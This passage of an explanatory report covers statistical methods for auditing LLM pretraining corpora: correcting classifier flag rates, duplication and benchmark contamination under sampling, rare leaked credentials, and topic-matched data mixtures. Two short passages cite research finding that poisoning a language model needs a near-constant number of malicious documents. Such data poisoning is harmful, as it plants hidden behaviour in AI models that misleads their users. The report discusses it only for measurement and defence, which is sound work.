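An analyst can allow for clustering by resampling whole sites instead of single pages when calculating the margin of error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, compared pairs of reviews and similarly resampled whole papers, because reviews of the same paper are related.

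### Why the flagged rate is not the prevalence

A classifier misses some harmful documents and flags some harmless ones. If p is the true prevalence, then

flagged rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 0.5% of documents are harmful, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. Out of 10,000 documents, 50 are harmful and the classifier flags 40 of them. It also flags 1% of the 9,950 harmless documents, or about 100. It therefore flags about 1.4% of all documents, nearly three times the true rate of harmful ones, and most of the documents it flags are harmless. With a specificity of 98%, it would flag about 2.4%.

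False positives matter most when the property is rare. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the fraction of views that go to rule-breaking content. They calculate that if the true rate is 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false.

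The 4.7% harmful rate for Olmo 3's mixture includes false alarms. The researchers asked a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, to regrade some of the flagged documents. Of 975 documents that the classifier had graded as severe, the second model agreed on 2.7% and considered 61% benign. The false alarms included source code, safety data sheets and website ownership records. The second model also lowered the grade of 85% of the documents at grade 3 and 98% of those at grade 4.

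These figures imply that between 0.5% and 1.8% of all documents were both flagged by the classifier and graded harmful by the second model. The range is wide because a document lowered from grade 5 or 4 may still be at grade 3. The researchers regraded only flagged documents, so they don't know how many harmful ones the classifier missed. They accepted the false alarms because they wanted to find as much harmful text as possible, not to estimate a rate.

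#### Correcting the flagged rate

In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests that solves the equation above for p:

p = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first example, this gives (0.01395 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00395/0.79 = 0.005, which is the true rate of 0.5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for labels produced by a language model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only a little more than 1. The denominator is then close to zero.

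When a property is rare, the corrected estimate can be unreliable even with a good classifier, because it depends on knowing the specificity very precisely. If the specificity in the example were 98.6% instead of 99%, the corrected estimate would be zero instead of 0.5%.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A rapid HIV test was positive for 5.3% of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, and the estimator's correction for misclassification lowers this to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 points, so the true rate could be near zero. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the test's specificity, which a separate study estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

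To estimate a specificity of 99% to within 0.2 points, people would have to label about 9,500 harmless documents. Uncertainty about the specificity alone would then give the corrected rate a margin of error of 0.25 points. If they instead labeled the same number of documents drawn at random from the corpus and counted the harmful ones, they could estimate a prevalence of 0.5% to within about 0.14 points.

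A better use of the classifier is to adjust the human count. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a method called PPI++, which starts with the rate among human-labelled documents. It then raises or lowers that rate depending on whether the classifier flags a larger or smaller share of the full corpus than of the labelled sample. In this example, it would reduce the margin of 0.14 points by about an eighth.

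### When error rates differ between strata

The correction also assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rates in the corpus as in the documents used to test it. Mendu and colleagues tested their prompt on 491 pages that two experts had labelled. GPT-4o flagged 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic. If no page counts under more than one kind of harm, about a third of the test pages were toxic, and GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 6% of the rest.

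But it flagged only 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages, so using the test figures in the correction would give a negative prevalence. Most of the test pages came from a pool that an earlier prompt had flagged as possibly harmful, so the harmless ones are unusually hard to judge. Edwards and colleagues list test data that don't transfer to the main study as one cause of such impossible results.

A classifier's error rates can also differ between strata. Suppose 80% of a corpus is ordinary prose, of which 0.5% is harmful, and 20% is technical text such as code and safety data sheets, none of it harmful. The classifier's sensitivity is 80%. Its specificity is 99.5% on prose but 95% on technical text, which makes it 98.6% for the whole corpus.

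| Stratum | Share of corpus | True harmful rate | Flagged rate | Rate after one overall correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 80% | 0.5% | 0.9% | −0.6% |
| Technical text | 20% | 0% | 5.0% | 4.6% |
| Whole corpus | 100% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.4% |

The single correction works for the whole corpus because 98.6% is the right average specificity for this mix of documents. It gives the wrong rate for both strata, and makes the harmless technical pages look like the worst part of the corpus. It also fails when the mix changes. For a second crawl with only 5% technical text, it gives −0.4%, when the true rate is just under 0.5%. Weighting the labelled sample to the second crawl's shares before applying the correction wouldn't help, because the average specificity changes along with the shares.

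Real detectors vary in this way. In the test by Mendu and colleagues, sensitivity ranged from 57% for ideological harm to 87% for sexual content. GPT-4o also tended to misclassify news reports about hateful statements as hate. FineWeb has about three times as many topical pages as Common Crawl, so this error could affect more of its pages. If GPT-4o wrongly labelled one topical page in ten as toxic, FineWeb's toxic rate would rise by about 1.2 points and Common Crawl's by 0.4. The small difference between the two corpora, 3.9% against 4.1%, could easily be an artefact of such errors.

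Researchers often have to assume that error rates measured on one set of documents also hold for another. The study of AI reviewers tested its automatic judge on pairs that included AI-written reviews, then applied the resulting correction to pairs written by people as well, which it calls a "plausible but untested assumption". Dobi and colleagues avoid part of the problem by drawing the documents for the test and the estimate from the same random sample. Edwards and colleagues advise using separate error rates for each group where the rates differ, which requires enough human labels in every group.

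### Disagreement about what counts

In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) ran three hate-speech detectors on 5.8 million pages from a random 1% of the files in a Common Crawl release. The detectors flagged 4.0%, 5.2% and 6.4% of the pages. They picked out different pages, despite the roughly similar totals. One was a word list that caught racial slurs. Another also flagged debates about racial supremacy, and many of the pages the third flagged were pornography that mentioned violence against ethnic groups.

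The rate measured with the word list also depended on an arbitrary threshold. Luccioni and Viviano counted a page as hateful if it contained at least three listed terms. A threshold of one term would have given a rate of 17.8%, and a threshold of ten would have given 1.2%.

Changing the definition of harmful can also reverse a comparison between corpora. Common Crawl is the most harmful of the three corpora by Mendu and colleagues' toxic rates. If topical pages also count as harmful, FineWeb is the most harmful and Common Crawl the least. Someone building a children's product might use this broader definition to avoid any mention of suicide.

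Corpus builders have not agreed on a definition of harmful text either. In a survey of 55 technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier found eight kinds of strategy for removing it, from lists of banned sites to classifiers trained on hate speech. In some reports, the developers say only that they followed their own safety policy.

Human annotators also disagree. One of two Czech annotators for *HPLT 3.0* marked 34% of documents as unnatural, and the other marked 1%. The 24–30% interval for Czech reflects only sampling error, so it doesn't cover this disagreement. Šuppa and colleagues clarified their rule partway through labelling, so that a fluent page written only to carry links or keywords counted as junk. That rule largely determines how a content farm is labelled.

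Weighting can't settle such disagreements because it changes only how much each document counts. In the formula μ = Σ Wₕ μₕ, the shares Wₕ are the same for both Czech annotators, but their labels give different subgroup rates μₕ, and would even if both read every document in the corpus. The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't help either, because it relies on sensitivity and specificity, which are defined by comparison with a correct label. The second annotator would have very low sensitivity if the first's labels were taken as correct, and the first would have poor specificity if the second's were.

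## Which properties of a corpus cannot be written as an average over subgroups?

The formula μ = Σ Wₕ μₕ applies to any property a person can judge from one document alone, such as whether a page is spam. Other properties don't fit it as they stand. Whether a document is a duplicate depends on the rest of the corpus, and the number of leaked passwords in a corpus can matter more than their rate. For such properties, a sample with the right subgroup shares can give a badly wrong estimate, and sometimes a random sample can too.

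### Shares below a threshold

Corpus builders often score documents for quality and drop everything below a cut-off. They can't calculate how much they will drop from only each source's share of the corpus and its average score. Suppose two sources of equal size, A and B, both average 3 on a 1-to-5 scale. Every document in A scores 3, while half of those in B score 1 and half score 5. A cut-off of 2 removes nothing from A and half of B, so the corpus loses a quarter of its documents.

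The share below a cut-off is itself an average, but of a different variable. Give each document a 1 if it scores below the cut-off t and a 0 if it doesn't, and let Fₕ(t) be the average of these ones and zeros in stratum h. Then

share of the corpus below t = Σ Wₕ Fₕ(t)

Matching works as well here as for any other rate if the researcher measures Fₕ(t) directly. A sample can get the average score right but the share of documents below the cut-off wrong. If the collectors favored middling documents over both very good and very bad ones, the errors in the average may cancel, but the sample will still contain too few documents below the cut-off.

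Small changes in a filter's cut-off can considerably change how much text it removes. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports results for filters that drop documents with too few words per line. A minimum average of 5 words removed 0.83% of the tokens, a minimum of 7 removed 2.32%, and a minimum of 9 removed 4.47%. FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages that score at least 3 out of 5 for educational value. To predict how much of a new crawl would pass that test, a researcher needs the distribution of its scores, not their average.

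The median of a corpus also cannot be found by averaging the medians of its subgroups. Suppose 60% of the documents in one source score 1 and the rest score 4, while every document in another source of the same size scores 4. The two medians are 1 and 4, which average 2.5. But 70% of all the documents score 4, so the median of the corpus is 4. The correct median is found by averaging the subgroups' shares at each score, using the weights Wₕ, and then finding the score at which the running total passes one half.

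The spread of scores also depends on differences between strata:

variance of the corpus = Σ Wₕ σₕ² + Σ Wₕ (μₕ − μ)²

Here σₕ² is the variance within stratum h. If every document in one source scores 1 and every document in an equally large source scores 5, the standard deviation is 0 within each source but 2 across the corpus. Keeping the score of every sampled document, instead of only the averages, solves all these problems. A builder who has already scored the whole corpus can publish the full distribution for each stratum.

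### Duplicates in a random sample

Suppose a corpus has a million documents, and 300,000 of them have exactly one identical copy elsewhere in the corpus, so the true rate of duplicated documents is 30%. A researcher draws 10,000 documents at random and counts how many have a copy in her sample. About 3,000 of them have a copy in the corpus, but each copy had only a 1% chance of being drawn too. She will find about 30 duplicated documents and report a rate of 0.3%, a hundredth of the true rate. Stratifying by language or topic wouldn't help, because a random 1% draw within each stratum would miss a document's copy just as often.

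If a document has m copies in the corpus, counting itself, and the sample contains a fraction f of all documents, then

chance that a sampled document has another copy in the sample ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^(m−1)

*The FineWeb Datasets* gives an extreme example, a simulated collection of 20 trillion tokens in which every document appears 100 times. In a random sample of one billion tokens, almost every document looks unique. By the formula, about 0.5% of the sampled documents would have another copy in the sample, compared with about 39% at 100 billion tokens and over 99% at one trillion.

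Dividing the estimate by f corrects it, turning 0.3% back into 30%, only if all duplicates come in pairs. A 1% sample would also show a rate of about 0.3% if 0.5% of the documents belonged to groups of 100 copies. That sample would contain some triplets, which pairs can never produce, so an analyst could tell these two corpora apart. But no analysis of a small sample works for every corpus. *Distinct Sampling for Highly-Accurate Answers to Distinct Values Queries and Event Reports* (Gibbons, 2001) cites a theorem by Moses Charikar and colleagues about estimating how many different values a dataset contains. For some datasets, any estimate from a 1% sample has at least an even chance of being wrong by a factor of nearly six.

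#### Sampling whole groups

The usual solution is to sample groups of copies instead of single documents. A program computes a hash of each document's text, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The researcher keeps every document whose hash falls in, say, the lowest 1% of possible values, so either all copies of a text enter the sample or none do. The corpus of a million documents contains 850,000 different texts, 150,000 with two copies and 700,000 with one. The sample includes about 1,500 of the texts with two copies and 7,000 of those with one. That makes about 10,000 documents, and 3,000 of them (30%) are duplicated.

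Gibbons's method works on this principle and doesn't require the researcher to know in advance how many different texts there are. The program starts by keeping every document. Whenever its storage fills up, it stops accepting about half of the remaining hash values and deletes the documents that have them. At the end, the number of different texts in storage, doubled once for every halving, estimates the number in the whole dataset. In tests on several datasets, the estimates were within 10% of the truth, while earlier methods based on random samples were typically off by 50% to 250%. However, the program must read all the data once.

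Very large groups of duplicates remain a problem for hash sampling. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) found that one text, about registering to log in, appears 1.8 million times in OSCAR, a corpus of 432 million documents. A 1% hash sample of OSCAR would probably contain no copies of this text. If it did contain them, they would make up about 30% of the sample, compared with 0.4% of the corpus. Counting the largest groups separately is safer.

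A builder who can hash every document can also count all the copies, as Elazar and colleagues did for ten corpora. In The Pile, an English corpus, 139 million of 211 million documents had at least one identical copy, partly because its builders had deliberately repeated some sources. If the duplicated documents all came in pairs, a random 1% sample would show a duplication rate of about 0.7% instead of 66%.

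Such a count is most useful if its result is stored with each document. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which presents a corpus of European Portuguese, describes software that can keep all the copies and record the identity and size of each document's duplicate group. Group size is then a property of each document, so an ordinary random sample can estimate the duplication rate. The number of different texts is the number of documents times the average of 1/size. For the corpus of a million documents, that average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × ½ = 0.85, which gives the correct 850,000.

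#### Copies across crawls and copies in meaning

Even a full count of duplicates can miss copies if it covers one part of a corpus at a time. *Olmo 3* removed identical documents within each of its 104 crawls, which shrank the collection by 24%. Comparing the crawls with one another brought the total reduction to 67%, so a crawl-by-crawl audit would have missed most of the copies. FineWeb deliberately removed duplicates only within each crawl, so copies in different crawls remained. *Primus* (2025), a collection of cybersecurity text drawn partly from FineWeb, removed duplicates across crawls from its highest-scoring text, reducing that text from 1.21 billion tokens to 0.23 billion.

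Near-copies have different hashes, so builders look for them with MinHash, which compares short runs of words. The Olmo builders ran it separately on 32 parts of the corpus. If documents were assigned to parts at random, two near-copies would have only a 1 in 32 chance of landing in the same part, so many near-copies could remain.

The rate of near-copies also depends on how similar two documents must be to count as near-copies. With FineWeb's settings, MinHash has a 56% chance of detecting a pair that shares 70% of its five-word runs, and a 98.8% chance of detecting a pair that shares 85%. A claim that a corpus is "deduplicated" therefore means little without the method and its settings.

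Documents can also repeat each other's meaning in different words. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, studied this in a version of FineWeb-Edu with exact and near-copies already removed. They converted 192 million documents into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. They drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents and measured the distance from each document to its nearest neighbor. Up to about a million documents, the average distance shrank along a smooth curve as the samples grew. Beyond 10 million, it shrank much faster than the curve predicted. Extrapolating from the smaller samples would therefore underestimate how many close neighbors the full corpus contains. In a corpus of machine-written text, the distance departed from the curve at samples about a tenth as large.

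### Overlap with test sets

If questions from a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions used to compare language models, are in the training data, a model may score well because it has seen them before. This is called contamination, and the usual measure is the fraction of test questions that appear somewhere in the corpus. Like the duplication rate, this fraction shrinks when the corpus is sampled. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and 240 of them appear once each in the corpus. A random 1% sample of the corpus will contain 2.4 of them on average, so the contamination rate will look like 0.24% instead of 24%.

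Test items that appear many times in a corpus are easier to find in a sample. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, found exact matches for 19% of HellaSwag's WikiHow test items in the training data of OLMo-2, Olmo 3's predecessor. The matched items had a median of 12 matches each. A 1% sample would still detect an item with 12 matches only about 11% of the time.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) drew a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data that preserved the proportions of its sources, and added all the smaller datasets used in later training. They then searched for items that described the same task as a test question in different words or contained the idea needed to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, and for 76% of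 the problems in a test set from the programming contest site CodeForces.

Yet such items were rare, at about 4 in 10,000 by their estimate. The two figures don't conflict, because one counts test problems and the other counts training items, but an auditor who reported only the second would make the contamination look negligible. The 76% also depends on how thorough the search is. When Spiesberger and colleagues checked only the closest match for each CodeForces problem, they found 28%. Searching the full corpus would probably give a figure above 76%, since their sample covered only 1% of the pretraining data. Their definition is broad, however. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and a large collection of code very likely contains one.

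#### Quality filters can concentrate test questions

*Gaperon* reports that 24% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, appeared in OLMo-2's training data, compared with 1% in OLMo-1's. These figures are rough because the search missed questions with altered formatting and counted phrases, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", that could have come from other sources.

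To test whether quality filters could explain the increase, the Gaperon team hid 35 test items among 99,965 FineWeb documents and had four classifiers rank all 100,000 by quality. The items were 15 questions from MMLU, 10 from the school mathematics test GSM8K and 10 from the science test GPQA. The DCLM classifier, which OLMo-2's builders had used, ranked all 25 MMLU and GSM8K items in the top 5%. Keeping only the top 5% of documents would increase those items' share 20-fold, from 25 in 100,000 to 25 in 5,000.

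The likely reason is that the DCLM classifier's training examples of good text were instructions with answers and popular Reddit explanations. It therefore gives higher scores to a short question followed by a direct answer, which is also the format of a test item. The Gaperon team's classifier, trained to recognize accurate and well-written text in general, did not score the test items noticeably higher.

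This experiment used only 35 items, each cleanly formatted with its answer, and real leaks may be messier and rank lower. OLMo-1 and OLMo-2 also differ in more than their filters, so the filter may explain only part of the rise from 1% to 24%. Still, an estimate of contamination made before filtering can't be applied to the filtered corpus. Restoring the original topic shares wouldn't reverse the increase if test items outrank other documents on the same topic.

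The remedy is to search the whole corpus for each test item. Elazar and colleagues did this for 82 test sets in four corpora and found 15 with at least 5% of their items in one or more of the corpora. Eight had more than half of their items in RedPajama. An average over all 82 would hide these, so a builder should report each test set separately. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of the Olmo team's data for reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, and found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the 1,000 puzzles in the ZebraLogic benchmark. The Olmo team has since corrected this. If each copied puzzle appeared once, a 1% sample of the data would have contained about five of them.

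Searching for exact matches doesn't catch rewording. Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether several standard methods for removing test items would catch the reworded pairs they had found. Together, the methods caught 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

### Rare items that matter by number

Suppose a researcher reads 3,000 random documents and finds no working passwords. Her estimated rate is zero, but the corpus may still contain many. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n random documents is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. For 3,000 documents the limit is 0.1%, or a million documents in a corpus of a billion. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons, who might otherwise take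 a run of cases without complications as proof that an operation is safe.

The last column below uses the size of a recent crawl, 2.16 billion pages according to Common Crawl's *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025).

| Random pages checked, with none found | Upper limit on the rate | Upper limit on the number in the crawl |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 21.6 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.16 million |
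| 300,000 | 0.001% | 21,600 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | about 216 |

Rates and counts need different sample sizes. A random sample of 3,000 documents bounds a rate as well in a corpus of a billion documents as in a corpus of a million, but the bound on a count depends on the fraction of the corpus sampled. If a researcher checks a small fraction f and finds nothing, the upper limit on the number of items is about 3/f. To be fairly sure that a corpus has no more than 300 of an item, she must check 1% of it, which is 10,000 documents out of a million but 10 million out of a billion. *Missing data as data* points out that a count of zero is much stronger evidence when the sample covers nearly the whole population. If the researcher checks half of a corpus and finds nothing, she can put the limit at four.

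The number of malicious documents in a corpus can matter more than their rate. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number needed to affect a model stayed nearly constant as the training data grew. A rate that is safe in a small corpus may therefore be unsafe in one a hundred times larger, where it means a hundred times as many malicious documents.

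Matching subgroup shares doesn't tighten the bound given by the rule of three. If the researcher spreads her 3,000 documents evenly over 30 languages, she has only 100 in each, and finding no instances in one language is still consistent with a rate as high as about 3% there. The rule also holds only if she draws the documents at random and recognizes every instance she reads. If she uses a quota sample, finding none doesn't limit how many instances there could be among documents that had no chance of inclusion.

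#### A full scan for leaked credentials

Truffle Security, a company that makes software for finding leaked passwords and access keys, has scanned entire collections instead of sampling them. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports on the company's scan of Common Crawl's December 2024 archive, which found 11,908 credentials that still worked, spread over 2.76 million pages. The archive has 2.67 billion pages according to Leon and 2.64 billion according to Common Crawl's *December 2024 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2024), so about 0.1% of pages contained a working credential. The rule of three gives the same figure as the limit when a sample of 3,000 pages turns up nothing, and a random sample of that size from this archive would have had about a 5% chance of containing no working credentials.

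A larger sample would have estimated the share of affected pages well, but not the number of different credentials. One key appeared 57,029 times, while 37% of the credentials, or about 4,400, were each on a single page. A random 1% of the archive would contain more than 26 million pages but only about 44 of those 4,400 credentials.

In 2026 the company scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets. The company has a commercial interest in showing that leaks are common, but it counted only credentials that its software had confirmed were working. The figure omits any credentials that the software can't recognize.

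Some of the most dangerous finds in the scan were among the rarest. It covered 187 million files and found 349 working access tokens for the code-sharing site GitHub, many of which allowed changes to other people's software. If each token was in only one file, a random sample of a million files would have contained about two of them. One credential gave access to personal data on what Ayrey estimates to be 3.7% of the world's population. Such a sample would almost certainly have missed it, and no average over files would reflect how much damage it could do.

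Only a full scan can identify which keys their owners need to cancel. It also shows when canceling one key fixes many copies. For example, someone pasted a key into a chatbot, a public dataset captured the conversation, and about 18 mirrors of the dataset then appeared, but canceling that key makes every copy of it useless. Full scans work well for credentials because software can test whether a key works. No comparable test exists for hate speech or misinformation, so people still have to check what a scan finds.

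### Two rates for one corpus

Suppose a corpus has 100 harmful documents of 200 tokens each and 900 other documents of 1,000 tokens each. The harmful documents make up 10% of the documents but 2.2% of the tokens (20,000 out of 920,000). Both rates are correct, but reporting either without its unit is misleading.

In general, if L is the length of a document in tokens and y is again its harm label (1 or 0), then

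token rate = document rate + Cov(L, y) / mean(L)

This has the same form as the bias from unequal chances of inclusion, with length in place of π. In the example, the covariance is −72 and the mean length is 920, so the token rate is 0.100 − 72/920 = 0.022. If length is unrelated to harm, the two rates are equal.

A source's share of a corpus's words can be larger or smaller than its share of the documents. The Slovak content farm has long pages, so its share of words is larger. The choice of unit can also change which source ranks as the largest. Elazar and colleagues found that the largest single site in C4 is the *New York Times* by pages and Google Patents by tokens, although neither supplies more than 0.05% of the corpus.

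Combining subgroup rates and shares measured in different units gives an estimate that is wrong in both units. Suppose that 5% of the web pages in Olmo 3's pool were junk, that the junk pages were half as long as the average web page, and that the other sources contained no junk. Web pages are 97.0% of the documents and 87.4% of the tokens. The pool's junk rate would be 0.970 × 5% = 4.9% by document and 0.874 × 2.5% = 2.2% by token. An analyst who labeled a random sample of web pages and then applied the published token shares would get 0.874 × 5% = 4.4%.

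The document rate is the right one for estimating how many pages someone would have to review or remove. A model trains on tokens, so the token rate better describes how much of its training comes from harmful documents. But the token rate counts every token in a harmful document, so if a 10,000-token forum thread contains one 50-token threat, all 10,000 tokens count as harmful. To measure the amount of harmful text, people have to mark the harmful passages.

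A researcher who records the length of each labeled document can report both the document rate and the token rate from the same sample. FineWeb includes a token count for every document. But when documents are drawn at random, a few long ones can heavily influence the estimated token rate. The Pile averages about 1,360 tokens per document, and its longest document, an encyclopedia, has 28 million. If a sample of 1,000 documents included that encyclopedia, it would supply about 95% of the sample's tokens, so its label would largely determine the estimate.

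Drawing tokens at random and labeling the document that contains each one is more reliable. A document's chance of selection is then proportional to its length L, and the fraction of draws that land in harmful documents estimates the token rate directly. To estimate the document rate, the researcher weights the same draws by 1/L.

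## Does a model trained on matched shares behave as the data estimates suggest?

A builder who knows the exact rate of harmful text in a corpus still can't tell how often a model trained on it will produce such text. A model trained on a corpus that is 2% spam might write spam twice as often as one trained on a corpus that is 1% spam, ten times as often or hardly more often. The rate is a poor guide to the effect of malicious documents, for example, because Souly and colleagues found that the number needed to poison a model was nearly constant across corpus sizes. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, also cite a finding that models may learn the facts in a knowledge-rich source only once its share of the mixture passes a critical level. Finding out how a corpus affects behavior therefore requires training models on different corpora and comparing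 them.

### The same shares with different pages

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing matching directly. It examines how much of a quality filter's benefit comes from changing the mix of subjects and styles, and how much comes from picking better pages within each.

WebOrganizer, a tool from Wettig and colleagues, uses two classifiers to sort web pages into 24 topics, such as health or politics, and 24 formats, such as tutorials or product pages. Pairing each topic with each format gives 576 domains. Wettig and colleagues started with 200 billion tokens of cleaned and deduplicated text from Common Crawl. They selected about 29 billion tokens from it in several ways, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on each selection, and tested the models on nine benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag (a test of common-sense reasoning).

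They studied two filters, the FineWeb-Edu classifier for educational value and the DCLM quality classifier. For each filter, they trained one model on the highest-scoring pages and another on random pages from the base corpus, sampled to match the topic and format shares of the highest-scoring pages. In survey terms, the second model's training data was a stratified random sample weighted to the filter's shares.

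| Topic and format shares | Choice of pages within each domain | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base corpus | Random | 51.6% | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | Random | 53.8% | 12.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | FineWeb-Edu filter | 54.2% | 14.7 |
| DCLM filter | Random | 52.8% | 12.5 |
| DCLM filter | DCLM filter | 55.1% | 14.0 |
| Tuned for MMLU and HellaSwag | Random | 54.6% | 12.6 |
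| Tuned for MMLU and HellaSwag | FineWeb-Edu filter | 56.2% | 13.8 |
| Tuned for MMLU and HellaSwag | DCLM filter | 56.1% | 13.7 |

Matching the shares recovered 84% of the FineWeb-Edu filter's gain in accuracy but only 35% of the DCLM filter's. The FineWeb-Edu filter raised science and technology from 4.1% of the text to 15.8%, and encyclopedia-style articles from 3.6% to 15.2%, so pages drawn at random in those shares were a fairly good substitute for the pages it selected. The DCLM filter raised those shares only to 8.4% and 6.9%. More of its gain seems to come from selecting particular pages within a domain, perhaps for features such as correct spelling that topic and format don't capture.

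In the last three rows of the table, the shares are the same and only the choice of pages differs. Selecting pages within each domain with either filter rather than at random raised accuracy by about 1.5 points. Two corpora with the same topic and format shares can therefore produce noticeably different models.

How well matching works also depends on which behavior we measure. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu-filtered data and the model trained on matched shares scored within half a point of each other on the benchmarks, but the filtered model was much worse at predicting ordinary web pages. The filter raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out text from the base corpus, by 2.6. Matching the filter's shares produced only 31% of that rise.

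The recovered percentages are less precise than they look. Each selection has one score and no error bars, and an error of half a point in the matched model's score would move the 84% by 19 percentage points. Wettig and colleagues also left out a tenth benchmark, BoolQ, as unreliable, because the model trained on DCLM's selection scored 9.4 points below the baseline on it. Including it would have cut the DCLM filter's gain from 3.5 points to 2.2. The contrast between the filters is more trustworthy than either percentage, since matching fell 0.4 points short of one filter and 2.3 points short of the other.

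Some builders now divide web pages by domain and give each domain its own filters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that its team did this because standard filter thresholds removed a lot of good technical text.

Newer selection methods can produce large gains, but it is often unclear how much of the gain comes from selection within domains. In *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026), a language model reads the raw code of each page and either turns it into training text or discards it. From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, this method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's. Models trained on the result predicted text better than models trained on DCLM or Nemotron-CC, with up to 12.9% fewer bits per byte. But these results compare whole pipelines, which can differ in their topic shares and text extraction as well as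 in which pages they keep. Isolating the effect of selection within domains would require holding the shares fixed, as Wettig and colleagues did.

### How builders choose the shares

DoReMi (2023) chooses mixture weights by adjusting them while training a small model. It uses distributionally robust optimization, which gives more weight to the domains where the model has the most room to improve. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that DoReMi's weights swing back and forth and are slow to settle.

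*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, treats this kind of optimization as an early approach. Many newer methods instead predict the best mixture with a regression fitted to small trial runs, as the Olmo 3 team did. RegMix, one such method, trained 512 models of one million parameters each on different mixtures of 17 domains. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) compares this to a classical mixture experiment, in which a researcher varies ingredient proportions that must add up to one. The small models only need to rank the mixtures in the same order as a large model would, not predict its exact score.

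Wettig and colleagues used a version of RegMix to tune their own shares. Its predictions for 50 held-out mixtures had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the small models' actual results. The best shares depended heavily on the benchmark. The mixture tuned for MMLU was 26.3% science and technology and 1.1% home and hobbies, while the one tuned for HellaSwag was 2.3% and 16.5%.

Some recent mixtures, like Olmo 3's, also account for quality. The open Marin project divided its documents into 40 topics and five quality bands, then ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to fit a regression over the 200 groups (Held, 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*).

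### Matching thousands of features at once

Topic and format place each page in one of 576 groups. A method called DSIR, which Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, published in 2023, matches the frequencies of words and word pairs instead. It starts with a large raw collection and a smaller set of target text, such as Wikipedia and books. A hash function assigns every word and every pair of neighboring words to one of 10,000 buckets, and DSIR counts how often each bucket occurs in a document. A document with counts z gets the weight

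w(z) = p(z) / q(z)

where p(z) is the estimated probability of those counts in the target text, and q(z) is their probability in the raw collection. DSIR then draws documents at random, without repeats, giving documents with larger weights a better chance.

Post-stratification is a simple case of the same formula. In the library survey, the only feature was age group, and the weight for younger people was 60%/80% = 0.75. DSIR uses many features and multiplies their ratios together. Suppose "theorem" is four times as common in the target text as in the raw collection, "discount" is a quarter as common, and everything else is equally common in both. A page that uses "theorem" three times and "discount" once gets a weight of 4³ × ¼ = 16.

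Xie and colleagues tested DSIR by continuing to train RoBERTa, an existing language model, on text chosen for each of eight tasks, such as classifying news stories or film reviews. The average score was 82.6 with random text, 83.5 with text chosen by experts and 83.8 with DSIR. Across eight selection methods, models tended to do better when the word frequencies of their training text were closer to those of the target (a correlation of 0.82). However, the differences in score were small, with all eight averages within 1.2 points of one another.

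Matching the wrong target can do much more harm. When Xie and colleagues trained models on text selected for the least suitable of the other tasks, scores fell by 6% on average and by 30% on a test of recognizing highly partisan news.

Word frequencies also don't capture some properties. Two medical pages, one giving the correct dose of a drug and the other a dangerous dose, can have nearly the same word counts and therefore nearly the same weight. A selection could match the target's word frequencies and still contain far more false statements than the target.

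### What a large weight costs

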